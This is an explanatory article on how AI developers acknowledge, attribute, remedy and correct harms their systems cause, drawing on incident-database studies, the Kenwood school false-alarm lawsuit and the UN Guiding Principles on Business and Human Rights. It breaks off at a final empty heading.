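# How AI developers should respond to communities harmed by their systems

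## AI incidents, the people they affect, and the parts of an accountable response

When an AI system harms people, the organisation that built it has to decide what to do for them as well as about the system. Researchers keep public databases of such events and increasingly study how companies respond. They borrow from law, the study of public accountability, restorative justice and corporate public relations, which differ on the purpose of a good response.

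On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home after football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of Doritos. Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches security-camera footage for firearms, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. The students sued in November 2026. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), their complaint alleges that police officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered the four onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, although officials had already cancelled the alert. In a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KRDO, Omnilert said that it regretted the incident and that "the process functioned as intended".

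An **AI incident** is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system harms people or nearly does. This includes cases where the company maintains that nothing malfunctioned. Some databases use narrower definitions. The AIAAIC repository, one of the largest, counts only sudden events that become public. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an incident is defined as a single event, harm that builds up over years, such as the gradual devaluing of human artists, is seldom recorded because it has no trigger.

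The **developer** is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, here Omnilert. The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the system on or for other people, here the county's public schools. One organisation can be both, and the roles can overlap in practice. Omnilert's own staff review alerts before passing them to school security, so the developer also helps run the system. Many products rely on models, data and tools outsourced to other companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls these networks AI supply chains.

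The **affected community** is the people harmed by an incident and those closely tied to them, whether or not they used the system. At Kenwood that means the four students and their families, and plausibly the schoolmates who watched the search.

### Harm to people who never used the system

None of the four students had signed up for Gun Detect or agreed to its terms. Li and colleagues hand-coded 499 reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), and most of these also harmed someone who had not interacted with the system. The most frequent cause was malicious use, which they recorded 198 times. Much of it involved deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video of real people). Companies lost money to faked voices and faces of their executives, and people found pornographic images of themselves that someone had made without their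 knowledge.

An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, that the vast majority of harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, which is plausible, since the victim of a deepfake is almost by definition someone other than its maker. But the methods also differed. The earlier team used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when a report left the outcome unclear. Newspapers are also more likely to cover deepfakes than data cleaning. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight. Still, many incidents harm people for whom the developer has no account, email address or contract, so a response that reaches only customers will miss them.

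### Being accountable to someone

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to test than common usage, in which "accountability" can mean anything from honesty to good management.

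Each element rules something out. A press release is not addressed to anyone in particular, and the company chooses what to put in it. A full technical report is more useful, but transparency alone does not give anyone the standing to cross-examine the company. Consulting community groups about the next product does not count either, because it does not require anyone to justify what has already happened. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be a fine, and they need not follow in every case. Bovens includes ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints and often have no power to punish, because a parliament can act on what they find.

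The next question is which forum the developer answers to. Courts, auditors, professional bodies, politicians and citizens' groups all call organisations to account, and they judge by different standards. A developer can satisfy several of them and still leave the people it harmed without an answer. For example, a company can fully inform investors about what an incident will cost and a regulator about whether it broke a rule, while a handcuffed teenager has no way to ask why a cancelled alert still brought armed police.

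Regulators act for the public and have powers that a family lacks. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that legal cases brought by regulators were far more likely to end in concrete consequences than cases brought by private parties. The US Federal Trade Commission's suit against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, ended in a $5 billion fine. But fines generally go to public bodies, not to the people harmed. Bovens was also doubtful about direct accountability to citizens and clients, because it often doesn't include the power to judge and sanction. He was writing about public institutions, and the problem is probably worse with private AI developers, which have no minister or voters above them.

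An **accountable response** is one in which the developer answers to the people harmed, accepts consequences and lets others check what it has done.

### The four parts of a response

Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository and sorted what followed into four goals: acknowledgement, attribution, remedy and reform. "Corrective change" is a more exact name for reform.

- **Acknowledgement** is saying publicly that harm occurred and to whom.
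- **Attribution** is establishing who and what caused the harm.
- **Remedy** is what someone does for the people already harmed, such as compensation, restoration or support.
- **Corrective change** is a change to the system or the organisation that makes the same harm less likely.

Xiao and colleagues also count fines and criminal charges as remedy. A fine paid to the state does not help the person harmed, so it fits better among the consequences in Bovens's definition. Some of the four parts are much rarer than others, and any of them can occur alone, since one does not naturally lead to the next.

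Acknowledgement is the least demanding part of an accountable response. The AI Incident Database, another of the main repositories, counts any official public statement from an allegedly responsible organisation as a "response". *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) requires only that a response directly acknowledge the incident, with causes and preventive steps optional. Omnilert's statement appears to meet this standard, though it concedes no fault.

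Outsiders often attribute a harm to a system or its developer, but nothing changes. ProPublica published an exposé of an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had devised for the Rikers Island jail in New York, and the jail kept using it. Developers can also use attribution to defend themselves. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its driving software, it released vehicle logs that pointed to driver error. Investigators have to establish both who failed and what kind of failure it was. A **competence failure** is harm from lack of skill or care, and an **integrity failure** is harm from dishonesty or from putting other aims first. A detector that confuses a crisp packet with a gun suggests a lack of skill. A vendor that knew about frequent false alarms and hid them from its customers would have committed an integrity failure, even with identical software.

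People can receive a remedy without any finding about what went wrong. General Information Services, a background-check company, and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports, without a court ruling. Corrective change can likewise leave people already harmed without a remedy. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, withdrew a "hot" filter after users objected that it reinforced racist standards of beauty, which benefited later users but did nothing for earlier ones. As Xiao and colleagues observe, companies do not have to explain such withdrawals or make them permanent, and a feature may return in modified form.

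The Kenwood lawsuit treats the parts of an accountable response separately. According to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, the complaint alleges that Omnilert supplied its service negligently, school officials lacked procedures to stop an armed response to a false alert, and the police carried out an unlawful stop. The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Both are needed because the damages would compensate the four students, while the order is meant to protect other pupils under the same cameras. If the allegations are right, a more accurate detector would not be enough, because the people involved knew the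 alert was false and the police came anyway.

### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

Hopkins and colleagues use different categories, and their terms are useful when several companies share the blame. In their hypothetical hospital case, one vendor's software turns doctors' speech into text in patients' records. An update improves the software overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors speak with certain accents. A second vendor's model reads the same records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because of the transcription errors, the model now underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond to them too slowly. The sepsis vendor may not know that the speech vendor exists.

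| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case | Nearest part of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Halting the harm, whether the responsible party or the harmed party does it | The hospital stops using the sepsis model | None; it comes before the four parts |
| Repair | Correcting the harm, with the aim of returning the harmed party to its earlier state | The speech vendor fixes its model | Remedy, sometimes corrective change |
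| Reparation | Compensating for the harm | Hospitals get discounts, patients get damages | Remedy |
| Prevention | Mitigating the harm before it occurs | Vendors test and disclose updates before release | Corrective change |

The difference between repair and reparation matters most when harm is physical or frightening. A vendor can fix a model and a bank can correct a credit record, but nobody can undo the harm of untreated sepsis or an arrest at gunpoint, so only compensation remains.

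Hopkins and colleagues deliberately leave acknowledgement out of their scheme. They treat recognition of the harm, by the responsible party or by anyone else, as a precondition of redress, while Xiao and colleagues count it as one of the reparative acts. If recognition is only a precondition, a newspaper can supply it and the developer can go straight to payment, but if people also need to hear it from the developer, payment alone is not enough.

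In their account, redress happens only if it is feasible and the necessary parties agree to it or have no choice. The first condition can be met without the second. A single company that owns every layer of the hospital's software can trace and fix the fault more easily than a string of vendors could, yet it has little incentive to admit fault or pay. This argument rests on a stylised case, not data, but it is a reason not to take a quick technical fix as a sign of willingness to compensate.

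### Three ideas of justice

What a response should achieve depends partly on one's idea of justice. *Punitive justice* holds that wrongdoers should face consequences in proportion to what they did. Its tools are fines, prosecutions and bans, and it can fully succeed without giving the victim anything.

*Restorative justice* starts from the needs of the people harmed. It works through acknowledgement, apology, dialogue and support, and the responsible party is expected to take part, not merely accept a penalty.

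*Transformative justice* means examining the conditions that made the harm possible, such as racism or economic injustice, and trying to change institutions and shift power. For Kenwood, that would involve asking why schools put thousands of cameras under automated weapons detection and whose children bear the risk of its mistakes.

### Crisis communication and what it measures

Companies in a crisis often take advice from a different tradition, crisis communication. In situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs, a manager first estimates how much responsibility the public will assign to the organisation. The estimate is low when the organisation looks like a victim itself, as with a false rumour, higher for an accident, and highest for deliberate or avoidable wrongdoing. A history of similar crises or of treating people badly raises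 it. The manager then chooses a public response that accepts about as much responsibility as the threat to the organisation's reputation requires.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI incidents and lists its three families of response. *Deny* strategies include flat denial, attacking the accuser and blaming a scapegoat. *Diminish* strategies are excuses and justifications. *Rebuild* strategies are apology and compensation. Omnilert's statement fits best under *diminish* because the company expressed regret and then justified the process.

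Coombs tells managers to warn people of danger and help them cope before attending to the organisation's reputation. But his theory is meant to protect reputations, and its measures of success are what the public thinks of the organisation, how angry people are and whether they still intend to buy. Most of that public learns of the crisis from the news, so a response can do well on these measures without helping any victim. The advice can even work against victims. According to the theory, a full apology after an accident brings no more reputational benefit than an excuse combined with an expression of concern, and it costs more, so managers should offer the excuse and concern instead. Experiments on apologies are needed to find out whether the people harmed would also see no difference.

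Popchanovska and colleagues criticize denial more bluntly, arguing that it protects a company's reputation without addressing the hazard and delays information that courts, regulators and the public need to act. They do not count it as denial when a company disputes technical claims but still makes corrections, which seems right because a developer may be honestly unsure of the facts. They also caution that a reported response is not proof that the company carried it out.

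**Reputation management** is a response chosen for how it makes the developer look, whether or not it helps the people harmed. A compensation fund could be reputation management or part of an accountable response. Outsiders can rarely see the motive, but they can see whether the money reached anyone, whether recipients could question the terms, and whether someone independent could check the fund.

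### The order of the work

With developers' past responses as the baseline, a developer has to decide what it owes and to whom. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are a common starting point. The developer cannot wait until that decision is complete to stop the harm and tell the people affected. It next has to find out what happened and then apologize. An apology is hard to make properly before the facts are known, and it raises the worry that admitting fault will make lawsuits more expensive. The developer then pays those harmed, through a settlement or a **redress scheme**, a standing procedure that decides and pays claims outside court. Some of them may want a **restorative process**, a voluntary, facilitated exchange in which they and those responsible discuss the harm and agree on what should be done. The developer then has to correct the system and show that the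 correction works. This order can change, since urgent fixes will often come earlier and an investigation may reopen the question of who was harmed.

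## What developers do after incidents now

No public register records what AI companies do after their systems harm people, so researchers count responses in the same press-based databases they use to count incidents. The most useful base rates come from Xiao and colleagues, who examined the 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC repository held before December 2024. They found some form of acknowledgement in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, corrective change in 28%, and remedy in only 15%.

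### Statements, payments and fixes

Those four totals combine ten kinds of action, listed here with the parties that most often started them.

| Action | Incidents | Share | Most often started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators (220), media (77), AI companies (72) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Harmed users (84), advocacy groups (44), harmed non-users (27) |
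| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, criminal charge, ban or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and courts (101) |
| Change to the AI system | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinued product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

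The 54% includes public outcry, but most of it comes from company statements, which include denials and justifications as well as apologies. For example, it counts the start-up Moodbeam's reply to critics who accused it of emotional surveillance in the workplace, in which the company said its product supported remote workers. The share of incidents in which a company said that harm had occurred, and to whom, must be lower than 51%, but the study does not show by how much.

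The other totals shrink in the same way. The total for remedy includes fines, which go to the state. Only compensation gave money or goods to the people harmed, and AI companies provided it in 5% of all incidents. The total for corrective change includes new laws and the removal of particular content, which can leave the system unchanged. AI companies changed the system itself in about 10% of incidents.

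People harmed by AI appear in these data mainly as plaintiffs and protesters. Those directly affected sued more often than regulators or advocacy groups did, according to Xiao and colleagues' counts, although the paper's discussion says the reverse. Harmed people started none of the changes to systems or policies, which is partly inevitable because only a system's owner can redesign it. More worrying, the researchers found almost no sign that companies consulted the people harmed.

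The researchers built the ten categories by hand from 200 incidents, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to produce the final count. The model read each incident's summary and linked articles, listed who had done what, and marked whether the text explicitly mentioned each action. To check it, three people labelled 20 incidents per category, ten with the action and ten without. The model identified the action correctly in 87% of these cases and scored 79% on who had started it. It scored 80% on compensation.

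These scores are less reassuring for rare actions. Half of the test cases contained the action, but compensation occurs in about one incident in 16. If the model was wrong in one in ten of the incidents where it reported no compensation, it missed about 100 payments, more than the 65 it found. Even then, statements would outnumber payments by more than three to one, so the ranking is much more reliable than the 6% figure. Xiao and colleagues also group together all firms that develop, deploy or sell AI, so their numbers don't cover developers separately.

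### Who gets an answer

Richards, Benn and Zilka applied a stricter test in *From Incidents to Insights*, which studied 962 incidents and 4,743 linked reports in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors have tagged formal responses by developers and deployers since 2023. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, and after reading them the researchers judged that only five were official statements that a company had volunteered.

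Most of the others either recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, blamed the supplier of the articles. The five official reports included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and an incident report from a company whose security robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn and improve, but didn't say what they had learnt or what they would do differently.

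The gap between these five reports and the other study's 541 statements comes mostly from different counting rules. Xiao and colleagues counted a quotation in a news story as a statement, while Richards and her co-authors counted only reports that companies made unprompted.

They also found tentative signs that organisations get fuller answers than individual users. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay harmed users, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. In seven incidents with a tagged response, the same company had built and run the system that harmed its users. Legislators held the company to account in three of these, and in the rest users mostly got a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. The pattern is plausible, since business customers can take their money elsewhere and regulators can impose fines, but it rests on a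 handful of cases.

Knowing who was responsible did not ensure a response either. Incidents in which the developer was also the deployer made up 45% of the database, but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Most of that 29% involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised, the police investigated, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The researchers suggest that people pressed lawmakers so hard because they had nobody else to hold responsible.

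Nearly all of the tagged reports record something other than a company's own answer, so the comparison mainly measures how strongly everyone else reacted. It shows that many companies stay silent after outsiders have named them, but not that companies answer less often once named. Large developers were especially quiet when another business had deployed their language model. The researchers found no response from them in those cases, although journalists could easily name the model's maker.

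### Denial, and whether responses work

The broadest study, by Popchanovska and colleagues, drew 9,705 entries from the two databases above and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They used a language model to extract the responses reported in each entry's article, and classified 6,893 entries with up to five labels each.

One category, *Avoidance and Denial*, applies when the responsible party publicly rejects responsibility, denies that harm occurred or refuses to act, or when an article reports that the party ignored a known harm, hid it or delayed for a long time. It accounts for 288 of the 23,994 labels and appears in 3.3% to 4.4% of classified entries, depending on the database.

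The 288 denial labels are closer to a minimum than a full count, so they don't show that companies seldom deny harm. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that silence rarely leads to an article, and their rules classify a company's legal defence as litigation. The model also set aside 2,803 entries in which it found no response. Some bare denials may have been lost at that stage, because its instructions asked for steps taken to respond to, contain or repair harm. A few of the 288 labels are doubtful. The model saw only the names of the categories, not their definitions, and it applied the denial label after an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

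The study cannot show whether any response worked. Each entry relies on a single article, normally the first one linked to the incident, and journalists describe promises much as they describe finished work. In January 2023 the technology site CNET told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors in its AI-written stories. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Someone who read only the January news would have recorded a correction. To judge effectiveness, researchers would need to follow each case to see whether the harm stopped or happened again, and none of these studies did so.

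### What companies tell investors

Companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are another public source besides press reports. Companies must describe in them their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that AI causes. The study matched incidents to filings using a standard list of 24 risk types. It included filings from before and after the event for 1,901 incidents.

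In half of these incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type before or afterwards.

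The 2% depends on how finely the researchers divide risks. When they grouped the 24 types into seven broad ones, the undisclosed share of harms to society fell from 98% to 58%. But the broad grouping is too generous, because it would count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as disclosure of harm to the press.

The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies' own incidents explain little of this change. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year after they had an incident of that type. Most companies added these disclosures at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When a company had already disclosed the risk, it left the passage unchanged or made only general edits after 88% of incidents.

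Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) followed 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies through the next 12 months of filings. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, they found incident-specific disclosure for 1.3% of the incidents. Both results exclude private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

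Investors are also the wrong audience for most of this information. Of the 383 AI safety failures that companies disclosed in filings, they described 245 as harming only the company, through lawsuits, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Someone harmed by such a failure would learn little from those descriptions.

### What press reports miss

The gaps in the press-based figures bias them in different directions, and the largest gap is harm that nobody reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) examines US conversations in which someone sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The paper estimates that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, based on OpenAI's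 figures for how many users seek this kind of support and how often its models answer badly.

The estimate counts bad answers rather than injuries and assumes that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, so only its rough size is informative. It still suggests that the databases contain a tiny, unusual fraction of the events a developer might respond to. Journalists usually ask a company for comment before they publish, while harm that stays out of the news prompts no statement and probably no payment. The figures of 51% for statements and 6% for compensation are therefore too high as shares of all harm.

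Harm that builds slowly, with no single trigger, is especially likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example. Each record came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account. A researcher can learn from such records that a company announced new protections for teenagers, but not whether the child involved noticed any difference.

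Confidential settlements, by contrast, make the 6% compensation figure too low for incidents that reached the press, because they usually don't appear in it. Late settlements lower it further. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide is among the cases that Xiao and colleagues counted, but their data end in December 2024. CNN reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, too late to be counted. Still, hidden or late payments would have to outnumber the recorded ones by more than seven to one for compensation to be as common as statements.

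Figures for corrective change leave out silent fixes, so they are too low, perhaps by a lot. Engineers retrain models, adjust filters and tighten monitoring without announcing it, and developers keep the records internal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot use internal incident records to analyse what happened or hold the developer accountable. A silent fix can prevent further harm, but the people already harmed are not told about it. Counting such fixes would therefore raise the rate of corrective change but not the number of accountable responses.

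Some figures are probably too high even for reported incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that journalists cover lawsuits, fines and settlements more than internal changes, which inflates the share of legal and financial responses. Counting announced changes that never happen inflates the share of corrections.

New reporting laws will fill few of these gaps soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems to the authorities, who don't have to publish the reports. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither state's law requires public disclosure.

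## Deciding what a developer owes and to whom

Developers' responses to past incidents are a poor guide to what they owe, because they have seldom offered much beyond a statement. A company might owe something to a person it has never dealt with for four common reasons: it was at fault, it helped cause the harm, it profits from the activity, or nobody else can repair the damage. Relying on any one of these alone gives the wrong answer in some cases.

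### Fault, cause, profit and ability

*Fault* is the most familiar reason for a developer to owe something. A developer that skips testing or hides a known defect should pay for the resulting harm. But in the hospital case that Hopkins and colleagues describe, the speech vendor may have tested its faulty update as carefully as anyone would, and the sepsis vendor may not have known about the update. If only careless companies owe anything, a patient whose sepsis went untreated gets nothing. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

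*Causal contribution* would cover that patient, but under that test nearly everyone involved would owe something. The chipmaker, the cloud provider and the microphone manufacturer all contributed to the bad transcript. At Kenwood High School, Taki Allen's bag of crisps contributed to the false alert, but nobody thinks he or the crisp company owes anyone an apology.

*Profit* seems a fair reason for owing something to the people harmed, because those who gain from a risky activity are usually not the ones it hurts. *Big tech, the state, or you?*, a paper on addiction to generative AI, assigns a key role to technology companies, which stand to gain most. The reason is stronger when the harm comes from how a company earns its money. Critics increasingly blame technology companies' business models for causing or worsening human rights harms, according to the UN paper *Addressing Business Model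 Related Human Rights Risks* (2021). But volunteers who give away an image model earn nothing when a pupil uses it to make nude pictures of a classmate, while a pension fund with shares in the cloud provider may earn a little. If profit were the only test, the pension fund would owe the girl more than the volunteers would.

A developer has good reason to repair a harm that no one else can repair, but that ability alone is not a good reason to make it pay compensation. Suppose the transcripts were wrong because the records platform had compressed the audio without telling anyone. The speech vendor might still be the only company able to transcribe the old recordings again, and it should do so, but it should not have to compensate the patients. A rule based only on ability would also reward a developer for making itself unable to help.

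It is better to use each of these reasons to answer a different question. Ability determines who has to act first, since a patient at risk cannot wait while companies argue about blame. Contribution determines which companies must answer for the harm, and fault determines how much of the cost each should bear. Profit is mainly useful when the party at fault is bankrupt or unknown, because companies that earn money from an activity can spread its losses across their customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) also combines the principles of transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability.

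### Causing, contributing and being linked

The usual standard for classifying companies by their involvement in a harm is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011. The principles apply to every business wherever it operates, even where local law imposes no such duties, though they are not a treaty and are separate from legal liability. The rights they cover include privacy, equal treatment and social security, so they apply to most of the harms in the AI incident databases. Under the principles, a company cannot offset a violation by doing good elsewhere.

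Under the Principles, a company's duties depend on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it, or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship.

| Involvement | Example | Duty to stop the harm | Duty to the people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A developer's own hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | End or prevent it | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
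| Contributing | A vendor hides its detector's false-alarm rate from a school | End its contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| Directly linked | A customer breaks the developer's terms and uses a general-purpose model to harass tenants | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | None, though it may choose to help |

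*Leverage* is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A developer has a lot of leverage over a paying customer because it can suspend access, rewrite the contract or offer training. Before ending a relationship, it should consider who would suffer, since cutting off a hospital's software overnight could injure patients. A company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable.

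The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most in practice, because a company that is only linked doesn't have to provide a remedy. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to describe themselves as linked. The Principles count omissions as well as actions, so failing to warn a customer can be a contribution. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted them, described the two categories as a continuum in a 2017 comment about banks. He placed companies on it by considering how far they enabled or encouraged the harm, whether they knew or should have known about it, and how good their efforts to prevent it were. By these criteria, a developer can contribute to a harm even if someone else used its system to cause it.

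The B-Tech project of the UN human rights office (OHCHR) applies the Principles to technology companies. According to its *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), these companies can fall into any of the three categories, and the people harmed are the best judges of whether a remedy works. The duties also extend to what customers do with a product. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* recommends that companies examine their own practices, including design and engineering, and influence their business partners. Design matters for AI because many of the choices that make misuse easy are made there, such as whether an image tool will undress a photograph of a real person. In 2023 the project published three papers that apply the Principles to generative AI.

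### What makes a complaints procedure effective

Companies should also have what the Principles call an operational-level grievance mechanism, a complaints procedure that people can use directly, without going to court first or alleging a human rights abuse. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism. The last applies only to procedures that companies help to run. The examples of failure are hypothetical.

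| Criterion | Meaning | How an AI developer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | The public relations team decides the complaints |
| Accessible | Those people know about it and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal | The form requires a user account, which the victim of a deepfake may not have |
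| Predictable | The steps, rough timings and possible outcomes are clear | An automatic reply gives no date and no next step |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms | The developer keeps the logs and expects the complainant to prove what the model did |
| Transparent | Complainants hear how their case is going, and others can see how the procedure performs | The developer never publishes how many complaints succeed |
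| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect recognised human rights | The developer pays only those who promise never to speak about the harm |
| A source of continuous learning | The operator studies complaints to prevent further harm | Support staff close fifty similar complaints without telling the engineers |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults users of the procedure on its design and seeks agreed solutions | The developer designs it alone and rules on its own conduct |

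A company must not use its complaints procedure to keep people out of court, but an AI company's terms of use can have that effect. Newman and Sawicki (2026) point out in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that such terms can shift legal risks to users and eliminate whole causes of action, though they also found some surprisingly user-friendly terms. People who never used the system never accepted its terms, so they may have better access to the courts than the developer's customers.

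### One wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a company uses another company's general-purpose model to build a tool for processing benefit claims, and a city welfare office buys it. A cleaner applies for housing support with a handwritten payslip. The model reads her monthly pay as weekly pay, so the tool calculates an income more than four times her real one and recommends refusal. A caseworker with sixty recommendations to review that morning accepts it. The cleaner goes four months without support, borrows at high interest and falls behind on her rent. The tool's maker knew from tests that the model read handwriting poorly, but designed the tool to show a single income figure with no warning.

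The welfare office caused the harm, because it made the decision. It should restore her claim, pay the arrears and cover the interest and late fees without waiting to find out which company made which mistake. Her case is urgent because eviction would be hard to reverse. The office should also have staff review every refusal that relied on a handwritten document. Governments also have human rights duties. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a UN report recommending that states systematically prevent, assess and remedy the risks of AI, especially in high-risk public uses.

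The tool's maker contributed to the harm, so it should make the tool flag uncertain readings, search its records for other claims with the same error, and warn its other customers. It should also reimburse the welfare office for a share of the costs, probably a large one, since it knew about the problem.

The model developer's duties depend on what it told its customers. If it published the model's weakness with handwriting and warned against using it for such decisions without human review, it is probably only linked to the harm. It should still preserve the version that misread the payslip, answer technical questions and press the tool's maker to fix the product. If it advertised the model as reliable at reading documents when its own tests showed otherwise, it contributed to the harm and owes a share of the compensation. In both cases it should check whether the same misreading affects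 other products built on the model, because it may be the only company that can see all of them.

The cleaner should only have to complain once, to any of the three. Hopkins and colleagues warn that people can otherwise be passed from one support channel to another. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants redress to work both up and down the supply chain. In this case, the welfare office would pay the cleaner first and then recover money from its suppliers.

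That works only if the contracts allow it. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by a group of independent experts, recommends using procurement to set such conditions. Buyers can require suppliers to provide remedies or cooperate in them, and to hand over documentation that helps explain the system's decisions. In high-risk settings, transparency should take precedence over trade secrets. One city may be too small to win such terms from a large developer, so the experts suggest that buyers act together. Otherwise, they may have to accept contracts that disclaim the supplier's responsibility.

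Buyers also try to pass responsibility on. When Spain's football league was fined over biometric identification in stadiums, it argued that it was not responsible for processing the data. Regulation doesn't fully settle such disputes. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act imposes different duties on different companies in the chain. Complying with those duties does not decide who should compensate the cleaner.

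### Deliberate misuse

Someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate causes the harm and owes the most. How much the developer owes depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented. If its terms of use ban fake nude images, it plainly foresaw them, and a ban it rarely enforces is a weak defence.

Anderson (2025) proposes a test for copyright cases that could be adapted to other harms. Liability would depend on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative design or process that could have made infringement by users less likely. For deepfakes, one alternative is a filter that refuses to undress photographs of real people, which would barely affect legitimate users. A developer that left out this filter contributed to the harm, while one that built a good filter is at most linked to the harm if a determined attacker spent weeks evading it.

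What the developer knew matters too. Shift (2026), a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles, suggests that company leaders ask how they learn about harmful uses of their products, and whether pressure to sell makes them less likely to notice. A developer can't claim it didn't know once it has seen warning signs about a particular user, as OpenAI had before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

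### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can run and modify it on their own computers. The developer usually can't see what those users do, suspend them or recall the model. It still has obligations, because it chose to give up that control.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly has its main duties before release, when it can still test for serious misuse and hold back a model that fails. After release, it can publish warnings, offer a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove copies adapted for abuse. Anyone who strips out the safeguards and publishes the result takes on much of the responsibility for the harm that follows.

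Liability rules could encourage developers to give up control of their models. Anderson notes that an ongoing relationship with users lets a developer send them improvements but may also make it liable for what they do. If developers were liable only for misuse they could still stop, they could avoid liability by publishing the weights and ending their involvement. Holding open developers liable for every misuse would be too harsh, since it could ruin a university team that gave a model away. A duty of care before release avoids both problems, but it leaves some victims with no one to compensate them except an abuser they may never identify.

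### Harm that no individual can prove

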